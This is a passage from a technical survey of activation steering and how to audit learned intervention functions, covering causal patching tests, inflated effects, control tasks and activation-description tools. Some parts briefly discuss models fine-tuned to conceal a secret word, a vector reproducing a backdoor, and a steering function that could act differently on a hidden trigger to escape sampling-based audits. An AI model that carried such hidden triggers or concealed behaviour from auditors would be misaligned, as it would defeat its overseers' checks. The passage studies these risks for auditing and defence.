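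The function of the large shared part is unknown. It might encode something common to all the training data, such as giving short answers from memory. Yang and colleagues wanted to merge adapters, not interpret them. Their method works on the hypernetwork's internal vectors before the hypernetwork converts them into weights.

*LatentSkill* (2026) studies adapters generated from written instructions for agents. It notes that SHINE's developers did not analyse the structure of the weights their system generates. For eight skills, five for household tasks in a text-based game and three for web-style search, the average cosine similarity between adapters was 0.982 within a domain and 0.910 across domains. The paper describes this as semantic structure. However, the household skills share passages on general advice and common mistakes, so the similarity between adapters may only reflect similar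 text, as with HyperSteer's prompt templates.

It also tested the strength claim by multiplying a generated adapter by a coefficient. On familiar household tasks, the success rate rose from 43.6 per cent without the adapter to 74.3 per cent at a coefficient of 0.6, then fell to 22.9 per cent at 1.2. On unfamiliar tasks, it peaked at 0.5 and fell to 8.2 per cent at 1.2, far below the rate without the adapter. The best coefficient varied between tasks. Task success is not the same as the amount of a concept, but these results show that a larger coefficient does not always produce more of a skill.

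Neither study identifies what a generated adapter reads from its input or what it writes to the output. A generated LoRA has the same form as an ordinary one, so the methods that interpret an adapter through its condition and steering directions should also apply to it. Because generating an adapter takes little compute, researchers can also change one sentence of the document, generate the adapter again, and see which parts of BA change and which answers change with them.

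## Causal tests against the model's own activations

Causal tests come closer to establishing the mechanism claim than steered text or cosines between vectors, neither of which can establish it. They compare an edit with the activations the model computes on real inputs, or check whether later layers use the edited value.

### A dormant pathway

A patch along one direction can change the output exactly as intended, yet use a route that the model never uses on real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has one input x, three neurons and one output. The network sets its neurons to h = (x, 0, x) and computes

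output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the output always equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could affect the output strongly, but it is *dormant*, because it stays at 0 for every input.

A base input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Patching along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 does not change the third neuron. The source activation has component 5/√2 along u and the base activation has 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)u = (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

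The two patches have the same effect, but the activation along u varies with the input because of the disconnected neuron, while patching it changes the output through the dormant neuron. No real input sets the dormant neuron to 2.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. They used distributed alignment search to train two directions that make the model prefer the wrong name, one in the neurons of an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and one in the residual stream.

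| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying all 3,072 neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, while copying a single learned direction removed almost half of it. The next weight matrix compresses the 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. Copying only the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions had no effect, but removing that part from the direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. As in the small network, much of the reading that set the size of the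 edit came from this part.

### Whether the pathway is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Real inputs move the small network's activation along (1, 0, 1), and that line need not be perpendicular to the directions the output ignores. A good direction can therefore also overlap with ignored ones.

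To show this, they test the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), by removing the ignored part, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the direction that everyone agrees is right.

However, this calculation depends on the vector's scale. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues expect, in a footnote, that rescaling it would increase the loss, but rescaling removes the loss and returns the output to 5. Even with rescaling, the test gives the same result for the third neuron and for u in the small network, because with only one output the part that remains always lies along (0, 2, 1). In GPT-2 the next weights keep 768 dimensions, and the test can distinguish between directions.

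They also argue that the network has two equally valid descriptions. In rotated coordinates, its output is x − x + x, and patching along u replaces the first x with the source's value. The patch therefore changes a real copy of the input, which another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the directions is artificial in their small network, but reply that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

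Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the learned MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers. They point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half of the preference. GPT-2's preferences were much larger, with the right name favoured by about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7 per cent of that preference, measured in log-odds, leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1.

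The comparison with the whole MLP matters more for the mechanism claim than the name does. Copying everything in the MLP did not push the model towards the wrong name, so the model was not using whatever the learned direction captured there to choose between the names on these inputs.

### An edit that the model computes with

A stronger test checks what the model does next with an edited value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task in which every edit has a predictable consequence. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. Each state has a visible part and a hidden bit. The visible part has four possible values and depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. The update rules come from two mathematical groups, Q₈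 and D₈.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned to write every intermediate state. The edit changed the activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. Within a 16-dimensional subspace, it added the average activation for the state with the opposite bit minus the average for the actual state. The written text stayed the same.

Suppose that, in a simplified version of the rules, move A keeps the hidden bit and move B flips it. The bit is 1 according to the text, and the edit changes the model's internal value to 0. A model that computes from the edited value will write 0 if the next move is A and 1 if it is B. An edit that merely favoured the answer "0" would produce 0 in both cases.

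Shih and colleagues scored only cases where the edited and original states lead to different answers. The next answer agreed with the edited state in 80 per cent of cases under the Q₈ rules and 91 per cent under the D₈ rules, compared with about 2 per cent after edits in random subspaces of the same size. For the *move-swap control*, they kept the edit and changed the next move. Answers fitted the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈.

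The edit might still have carried a ready-made next answer. A control experiment tested this by copying in an activation from a real text where the hidden bit had the edited value but a different answer came next. The model followed the current move in 80 per cent of cases for Q₈ and 90 per cent for D₈. The main result also held in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93 and 94 per cent.

The mechanism claim held only in the version of the model trained on the intermediate states. The detection claim also held in the versions without that training, where a probe could still read the hidden bit perfectly because the token itself encodes it. In those versions, however, the edit left the next answer at chance.

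This successful edit depends on the input, because the added vector depends on the current state. It amounts to a lookup table with one vector for each of the eight states. An edit can therefore vary with the input and still act on a quantity that the model uses. However, this result comes from an unusually favourable case, in which fine-tuning taught the model to write that quantity down.

### Function vectors and natural changes

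Shih and colleagues then tested *function vectors*, a common kind of steering vector that combines the average outputs of a few attention heads on a task. In the Q₈ task, steering with a function vector produced the target next state in 64 per cent of new cases, not far below the state edit's 80 per cent. But the two edits had a median cosine of only 0.25, and at most 13 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace.

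A low cosine does not prove that two edits work differently, so the next test compared the edits with natural activations. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. For each query, one prompt had ten correct examples and another had the same examples with their answers shuffled. The *natural change* is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token.

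If steering recreates the activation that the model normally computes for the task, then copying that activation should work, and so should a steering vector of natural size. The table shows the gain in the log-odds of the right answer as a percentage of the gain from copying the natural activation at the chosen layer and all later layers.

| Edit to the run with shuffled examples | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
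|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at the chosen layer and all later layers | 100 | 100 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector at the length of the natural change | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |

The function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled to natural length, they had almost no effect, and the natural activation also had almost none. These vectors therefore do not steer by recreating the model's usual activation at that layer.

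In Qwen, the shortened vector's effect shrank in proportion to its length (54.4 / 77 ≈ 0.7), so length alone accounts for the change.

The choice of layer also limits the copying test. Shih and colleagues edited Qwen at layer 7, but the attention heads that supply its function vector are in layers 16 to 18. In Llama they edited layer 8, but the head is in layer 13. If the last token gets the task information from those heads, it does not yet contain that information at the edited layer, so copying its activation there could not help. The reference edit, by contrast, includes the final layer, where the activation alone determines the scores for the next token. Copying the activation just after those heads would be a fairer test.

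The vector might still turn into a natural task representation at a later layer. A test on a wider set of four language tasks added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it removed the task-specific effect until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The test found no sign that earlier layers had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task.

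The label on a function vector can also be misleading. In Qwen, a vector from a different task, scaled to the same length, produced 66.5 per cent of the reference gain, which was more than the past-tense vector produced. A random direction produced 17.5 per cent. In Llama, none of the alternatives exceeded 8.5 per cent, so the translation vector was much more specific.

These comparisons cover one task and one layer per model, with 64 prompts each. Shih and colleagues chose each task and layer because steering worked well there. The difference in specificity could come from the task as easily as from the model.

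### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Whole-state patching has no trained part, so its effect comes from the network alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, therefore propose it as a reference for any learned direction. Learned directions often have larger effects than whole-state patching. For example, the direction in GPT-2's residual stream reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole activation.

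Such an excess does not imply that the direction has isolated the concept from interfering information, as a short proof shows. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output score, here the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's. To first order, copying the whole activation changes the score by w·Δ. Patching along a unit-length direction u adds (u·Δ)u to the base activation, which changes the score by (u·Δ)(w·u).

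Now split the space into perpendicular directions u₁ to u_n, each of length 1. Since Δ is the sum of its components along them,

(u₁·Δ)(w·u₁) + … + (u_n·Δ)(w·u_n) = w·[(u₁·Δ)u₁ + … + (u_n·Δ)u_n] = w·Δ

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the score in the opposite direction.

In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the natural change is Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between them.

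| Patch | Added to the activation | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The input changes only the first number. The halfway direction scores higher because it also changes the second. Nothing in the natural change interfered with the concept; the perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves the second number back.

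For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect of one direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole activation, where θ is the angle between w and Δ. At 45 degrees this is 1.21. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last activation before the output, which would allow a direction to have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole.

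Comparing effect sizes does not detect every dormant pathway. In the three-neuron network, the best direction would have 2.08 times the effect of the whole activation, but the misleading direction u has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. An effect of normal size can still come through an unusual pathway, so this comparison can supplement the move-swap control but not replace it.

### How the training objective inflates an effect

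Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with distributed alignment search in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The method's usual objective is cross-entropy, the loss also used to train language models to predict the next token. At the last activation, the resulting directions had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model.

They then trained again from the same initial directions, changing only the objective, to the squared difference between a direction's effect and the effect of the whole activation. The two effects then differed by a median of 3.0 per cent, so most of the excess had come from the original objective.

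Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the desired answer. Suppose the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 on the real source input. A patch that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.105, while one that raises it to 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. Training with cross-entropy therefore favours the patch that overshoots. A squared error is smallest when the patch matches the natural effect, and it penalises both overshooting and undershooting.

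The same thing happened in six smaller models, where directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Training with squared error removed most of this excess, but only when the target was the effect of the whole activation at that place. When the target was the effect of changing the entire input, the directions overshot about as much as with cross-entropy.

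Much of the excess effect of learned directions inside the models, compared with copying real activations, came from changes in attention. When Qwen2.5-0.5B read a film review, copying the whole activation at one verb produced 9 per cent of the effect of changing the entire input. Intervening along a learned direction there produced 86 per cent, but this fell to 9 per cent when attention was held at its original pattern. The direction had made the model attend more to the verb, while copying the real activation barely increased that attention.

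An untrained direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation. On most tasks, patching along the difference of means had about 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole activation, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect. The difference-of-means result is somewhat reassuring for steering vectors computed that way, but a patch between runs is never longer than the natural change in the activation, whereas an engineer can multiply a steering vector by any coefficient.

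### When strong steering stops moving the readout

Measuring how a concept's own detector responds to steering is another way to check the mechanism claim. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested difference-of-means vectors for mathematical concepts in two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each of the twelve pairs tested had a general concept and a special case of it, as a field is a special case of a ring. While the model wrote about the specific concept, Gangloff added or subtracted the vector for the general one.

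Gangloff then ran the unsteered model on the finished text and projected its average activation onto the same concept vector. This *readout* should rise when steering adds the vector and fall when steering subtracts it. In the larger model, it did so only for strengths between 0.15 and 0.55, where 1 means an edit with the same length as a typical activation. The range was narrower in the smaller model.

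At strengths of 1.3 and above, the readout no longer moved in the direction of the steering. Subtracting the vector raised it by 28 to 209 standard deviations, while adding the vector changed it by between −12 and +3. The text at these strengths consisted of repeated connectives or stray punctuation, and the readouts of other concepts had risen too, so the reversal does not mean that subtracting the vector put the concept into the text. The result still refutes the strength claim outside the narrow range, and it suggests that a detector built on ordinary text is unreliable on text this degraded.

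At moderate strengths, steering moved the readout by 0.21 standard deviations on everyday questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week. Inserting one real sentence about the concept moved it by 0.15. A language model judge detected the inserted sentence but not the steering. Steering can therefore move the readout without making the text noticeably more about the concept, so agreement between a vector and its own readout is weak evidence for the mechanism claim.

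The vectors are also almost perpendicular to the directions that make the model write the concepts' names. Gangloff calculates that, at typical cosines of 0.01 to 0.02, a concept vector needs 50 to 100 times the strength of the best writing direction to promote the name equally. For emotions, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09, which lowers the factor to between 11 and 18. Results from emotion vectors may therefore overstate how well a detection vector steers.

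### What follows for input-dependent edits

None of these experiments used CLAS, HyperSteer or FLAS, so any conclusion about those methods is an inference. All three train on the next-token cross-entropy loss of example answers. This loss keeps falling as the answers become more likely, even after the edit's effect exceeds that of the model's natural change. The edits are also less constrained than a patch between two runs, because a CLAS coefficient can be any size and no natural activation limits the vectors that HyperSteer and FLAS produce.

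Inflated effects are therefore likely, so a high steering score would be poor evidence for the mechanism claim. FLAS's lead over prompting in the 2-billion-parameter model might be inflated in this way, or it might come from training on answers written by the same language model that judges the test. HyperSteer was also trained on such answers but scored below prompting in that model, so this training does not always produce a lead.

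L2S should be less prone to inflation, because its training minimises the squared distance to a measured difference between activations. Parekh and colleagues' results fit this, since the predicted vectors produced about as many harmful responses and expert referrals as the measured differences they were trained to match. But both kinds of vector were multiplied by a coefficient, so the edits may not have been of natural size.

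Comparing an edit with the natural change for the same input is more informative for a function than for a fixed vector. Suppose that asking for honesty changes the activation by (2, 1) on one prompt and by (2, −1) on another. The best fixed vector is the average, (2, 0), which misses both changes by 1 even if the model uses the quantity this vector changes for honesty. A mismatch of that size is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism. A function can produce a different vector for each prompt, so averaging cannot explain its mismatches. If it produces (0, 6) and (0, −6), its edits are almost three times as long as the natural changes and contain only the component that differs between the prompts.

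Such a mismatch is only a reason for doubt, because later layers may not use some of the difference. Comparing effects is therefore better than comparing vectors. An engineer can run the model on each prompt with and without an instruction to show the behaviour, copy the whole activation from the instructed run into the uninstructed one, and compare the resulting change in output with the change from g(h). The choice of layer matters, as function vectors show. If copying the whole activation does nothing at a layer, the natural change there is too weak to serve as a reference, and the engineer should try a later layer. An instruction also changes more than the intended concept, so the comparison should use several wordings.

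To use the move-swap control with input-dependent edits, the engineer has to save the edit from the original run and reuse it after changing the question. If the steering function computes a new edit for the new question, it may compute the new answer itself, and the engineer would then wrongly attribute that computation to the model.

For example, suppose the prompt tells a model to answer wrongly and asks "Is Paris inside France?", and a CLAS edit changes the answer to "yes". The engineer saves the edit at every token and applies it to the same prompt with "outside" in place of "inside". The model should say "no" if the edit cancelled the instruction to answer wrongly, but "yes" again if it only favoured the word "yes". This test would be worth trying on the quiz task, where Hsu and colleagues found that random directions worked about as well as the concept direction.

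## How to audit a learned intervention function

Each causal test covers one edit, but a learned function can produce a new edit for every prompt. An engineer therefore also needs to know how much the edits vary, what causes the variation and whether it matters. An audit can answer much of this in six steps. The first three require only the finished function and a set of inputs. The fourth requires the original training data and code, the fifth requires the function's weights, and the sixth requires a separate model that describes activations.

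An invented function illustrates the first three steps. It computes edits for honesty and formality on two prompts, a chat and a news report. Adding a vector v to the three-number activation changes the honesty score by (1, 2, 0)·v in the chat and by (1, −2, 0)·v in the report. It changes the formality score by (−1, 0, 0)·v in both.

| Concept and prompt | Edit | Effect of this edit | Effect of the concept's average edit | Effect of the edit made for the other prompt |
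|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, chat | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Honesty, report | (2, −1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Formality, chat | (−2, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Formality, report | (−2, 0, −2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Step 1: replace the function by its average

Average the edits for one concept over many prompts, then steer every prompt with that average. The quantity to report is the share of the effect that remains:

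(score with the average − unsteered score) / (score with the function − unsteered score)

In the table, the average vector keeps 50 per cent of the effect for honesty and 100 per cent for formality. In Parekh and colleagues' test of L2S, the average vector kept 59 per cent of the reduction in unsafe responses.

The average should leave out the edit for the prompt being tested. To first order, the effect of an average edit is the mean of the effects of the edits in it. For honesty in the chat, that is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, all of which comes from the chat's own edit, so leaving that edit out reduces the effect to 0. With 100 prompts, leaving it out changes the result by only about one percentage point.

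Averaging edits that point in different directions also produces a shorter edit, so the engineer should repeat the test with the average rescaled to the usual length. Shih and colleagues rescaled their comparison directions this way, including a held-out average. To separate the effects of direction and strength, the engineer should also test each edit's own length with the average direction, then its own direction with the average length. These runs would show why HyperSteer gains from reading the prompt.

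An average share near 100 per cent means that the function works much like a fixed vector on the tested inputs, as some LoRA adapters do. But the average would still be almost 100 per cent if the function added the same vector on 999 prompts and a completely different one on the next. Also reporting the lowest share on any single prompt would reveal such an exception.

### Step 2: split the variance

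Run every concept on the same prompts and write each edit as a sum of four parts:

edit = overall mean + concept part + prompt part + residual

The concept part is the concept's average edit minus the overall mean, and the prompt part is the prompt's average edit minus the overall mean. The residual is the rest of the edit's deviation from the overall mean, which depends on the particular combination of concept and prompt. In the example, the overall mean is zero. The concept averages are (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), each with squared length 4. The prompt averages are (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, −0.5, −1), each with squared length 1.25, and the residuals also have squared length 1.25. The total variance is 6.5, of which the concept accounts for 62 per cent and the other two parts for 19 per cent each.

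The second quantity is the effective dimension of the edits. Shafran and Geva use the *participation ratio* for the output's sensitivity, and the same formula works here. If the variances along the edits' principal axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The variances here are 4, 2 and 0.5, which gives 42.25/20.25, or about 2.1 dimensions.

These figures should be compared with a baseline. In a table of two concepts and two prompts, random vectors would on average put a third of the variance in each part. If each concept has its own prompts, the effect of a template shared by those prompts can be counted in the concept part. The audit should also report the length of the overall mean, because the variance leaves it out and a function may push every output towards one writing style.

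Variance alone can be a very poor guide to which edits depend on the prompt in a way that matters. Averaging the two edits works perfectly for formality and poorly for honesty, because the output ignores the third number. The cosines suggest instead that formality is the concept without a stable direction, since the cosine is 0 between the two formality edits and 0.6 between the two honesty edits.

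Splitting the variance of the score changes, J(x)g(x), partly solves this. In the example, each concept's edit differs between the two prompts but changes the two scores by the same amounts on both, so the concept explains all of the variance in score changes. The variation in a concept's edits either has no effect on the scores or compensates for differences in how the model responds to each prompt. The next step can distinguish these two cases.

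### Step 3: apply one input's edit to another

An auditor can test whether edits transfer between prompts by saving the edit from a donor prompt, adding it to a recipient prompt, and dividing its effect by that of the recipient's own edit. In the example, this ratio is 1 for formality, because the edits differ only in a component that has no effect. It is 0 for honesty, because the two prompts need to be steered differently. Shafran and Geva ran this test on the best direction for each text, which kept at most 0.4 of its alignment on other texts, but a trained function's edits may transfer better.

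The engineer should report the whole table of ratios, since the mean adds little to step 1. A mean of 0.5 could come from edits that all transfer half as well as the recipient's own edit. It could also come from two equal groups of prompts, with perfect transfer within each group and none between them. In the second case, a switch between two fixed vectors could replace the learned function, and the engineer could inspect both vectors.

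A donor edit can also reveal that the function is supplying the answer. If the edit made for "Is Paris in France?" makes the model say "yes" to "Is Rome in France?", the edit may encode the answer "yes" rather than make the model more truthful. To judge whether an effect is suspiciously large, the engineer can compare it with the effect of whole-state patching, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do for learned directions.

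The test is harder to run on functions such as FLAS that compute a new edit for each token, because the tokens in two texts rarely correspond. It also covers only pairs of sampled inputs, and 1,000 prompts already make about a million pairs.

### Step 4: retrain on a task with no meaning

A flexible function may succeed by doing the task itself. Researchers who study probes face the same problem, and Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe trained to label words as nouns or verbs could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using any information about the sentence. A *control task* measures how well a probe can memorise in this way. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train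 the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy.

For an intervention function, the control task uses random behaviours instead of random labels. If the function is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, the auditor tosses a coin to assign each topic, such as locks, tax or chemistry, to "refuse" or "answer", then retrains the function on this assignment and tests it on new questions about the same topics. If the function succeeds on 90 per cent of the real task and 85 per cent of the control, its selectivity is 5 points, and it can evidently sort topics without using the model's own concept of harm. A control score of 55 per cent would make the real result stronger evidence that the function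 uses that concept.

Tossing a coin for each question separately would not work as a control, because no rule would carry over to new questions. Every function would fail the control task, so selectivity would always look high.

The engineer can also test the output directions by freezing them at random values and retraining the rest of the function. In the CLAS experiments, this kept most of the improvement. If real and random directions perform similarly, the directions' names explain little of the result.

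*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random control task may be unlike language and trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing functions on the same model, and even high selectivity does not establish the mechanism claim. An outside auditor who has only the finished function cannot run this step.

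### Step 5: differentiate the function

The derivative of g at an activation h is a matrix, D(h), that describes how the edit changes when h changes slightly. Its largest singular values measure how strongly the edit responds. The matching input directions are the changes in h that affect the edit most, and the output directions are the resulting changes in the edit. For CLAS the matrix is dcᵀ at every activation, so differentiating recovers the sensing vector c and the steering direction d.

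For a larger function, the engineer needs to repeat this calculation at many activations. The engineer can compare the main input directions with probes for known concepts, then change the text to test any match. If the function seems to respond to politeness, adding "please" should change the edit. Multiplying by the model's Jacobian gives J(h)D(h), which leaves out any change in the edit that doesn't affect the output.

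Small changes to the activation are a poor test of an intervention that acts like a switch. In the earlier example of a predicted vector, the edit depended on tanh(h₁ − h₂), whose slope is 0.42 when the difference is 1 but only 0.0002 when it is 5. At 5, the difference determines the edit almost completely, even though the derivative is close to zero. CAST's gate has a derivative of zero everywhere except at its threshold. It is therefore better to test large changes as well as computing the derivative, for example by replacing the activation with one from a different prompt.

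An optimiser can also use the derivative to search for inputs that make the edit unusually long or turn it far from its average direction. This search can find behaviour that random sampling would miss, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that no such inputs exist.

### Step 6: describe the edits

Sparse autoencoders can break an edit down into named features, but applying one directly to a steering vector gives the wrong answer. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a corrigibility vector in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The resulting description mostly reflected the autoencoder's own constant offsets, since a vector of zeros produced similar values. The strongest feature had a value of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and the next strongest had values of 36.34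 and 35.94.

Lengthening the vector does not help. The offsets are meant to cancel large components that all ordinary activations share. Taking a difference of means already removes those components, so the offsets have nothing to cancel.

The other problem is that an autoencoder's features cannot take negative values, while an edit can reduce a feature. Of the features active on either kind of training prompt, 51.2 per cent were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour. The autoencoder can represent a reduction as zero, or as an increase in a feature that points the opposite way.

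Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two original activations separately and then subtracting the results. An engineer can adapt this to a function by decomposing h and h + g(h), but this method doubles the autoencoder's error and does not help if the edit moves the activation to a place that no real text would produce. A partly random autoencoder is a useful control. Korznikov and colleagues found that such autoencoders came within 3 to 8 per cent of trained ones when a probe could use five features at once.

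Newer tools describe activations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, describes an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward was higher when the rebuilt vector was closer to the original.

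This reward does not require the description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that NLAs make false claims about the text at a rate that does not fall with training.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example of the typical error. The text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) correctly described an event promoting Korean at an American university, but placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. In an audit, the general theme of a description is more trustworthy than its details.

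Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the NLA's descriptions by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded accurate statements. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Even the short stage made the NLA less likely to name a steering vector's concept. They tested this by adding vectors for 58 concepts, each with the norm of a typical activation, at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. The standard NLA reads layer 24, but it named the concept more reliably when given an activation from layer 12 or 18. Engineers should therefore read the activation soon after the edit, or use an NLA that reads many layers.

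An edit is the difference between two activations, but natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained on whole activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested whether this matters by using NLAs to describe how the activations of models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word differ from the original model's. In Qwen2.5-7B, 9.2 per cent of descriptions named the secret, averaged over all token positions. After the NLA was trained further on differences, this rose to 35.8 per cent for words outside the training set. In Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

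The low averages include positions where the difference contains little information, and an auditor could choose better ones. Still, an older combination of tools did better than both NLAs and activation oracles in another test, where Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried to identify what three harmful fine-tunes had taught a model. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5. The older tools averaged 3.55, activation oracles 3.18, and NLAs 2.67. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

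Activation oracles have similar faults. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness, and adds that an oracle may merely reconstruct the input text and reason from that. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles failing to name concepts that are present in an activation, so an oracle's failure to name a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent.

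The best procedure is probably a matching test, in which someone matches descriptions to four vectors: the edit, a vector of zeros, a random vector of the same length and an edit for another concept. The auditor should report how often they succeed, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A control of this kind exposed a flaw in the secret-word test, where the NLA's output included "book" for nearly every model. If the auditor can list the plausible concepts in advance, the oracle should score each one. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that this gave higher accuracy and more reliable confidence than the other methods they tried.

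No description can replace steps 1 and 3. Bazzani and Mossing cite tests in which NLAs and several other tools did not help predict whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour, which is close to what an auditor needs to know.

### What sampling cannot rule out

All six steps examine only a sample of inputs, and the function may behave differently on other inputs. For example, it could add an ordinary honesty edit on every test prompt but an entirely different vector when a prompt contains a particular product code. An engineer could rule this out for a fixed direction by inspecting it once, because the vector is the same for every input.

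Random testing can bound the rate of surprising edits. If a fraction p of inputs produces a surprising edit, the chance of finding none in 3,000 independent random inputs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. Finding none in 3,000 inputs therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still make up to about 1,000 surprising edits daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests with no surprising edits.

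The bound holds only for the distribution the sample was drawn from. Users may later ask different questions, and an attacker will look for the exceptions. The bound also assumes that the engineer recognises every surprise. If the engineer recognises only half of them, the bound doubles.

Fixed vectors can also cause unexpected behavior on rare inputs, as shown by the constant vector that reproduced a backdoor. The model's response to a fixed vector can change on a rare input, and with a learned function the edit itself can change too.

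### Fixed vectors under stress

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, measured how well fixed vectors survive changes of context. They chose one strength for each vector in advance and kept it for every test. A vector then had to pass three gates:

- On ordinary prompts, the average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, with limits on accuracy and consistency as well.
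- Accuracy on general benchmarks must not fall by more than 2 points.
- Under every kind of stress, the probability must stay at 80 per cent or more of its ordinary value.

The stress tests included assigning the model a role, telling it to take a stance, replacing the options A and B with 1 and 2, translating the question into Chinese, and encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Another test used a vector computed from a tenth of the data.

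Only the refusal dataset went through every test, with two kinds of vector in each of four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate. Difference-of-means vectors passed the second gate in every model, while probe directions failed it, lowering general accuracy by 5 to 11 points. One combination passed the third gate. The table gives the probability of the target answer for the difference-of-means vectors.

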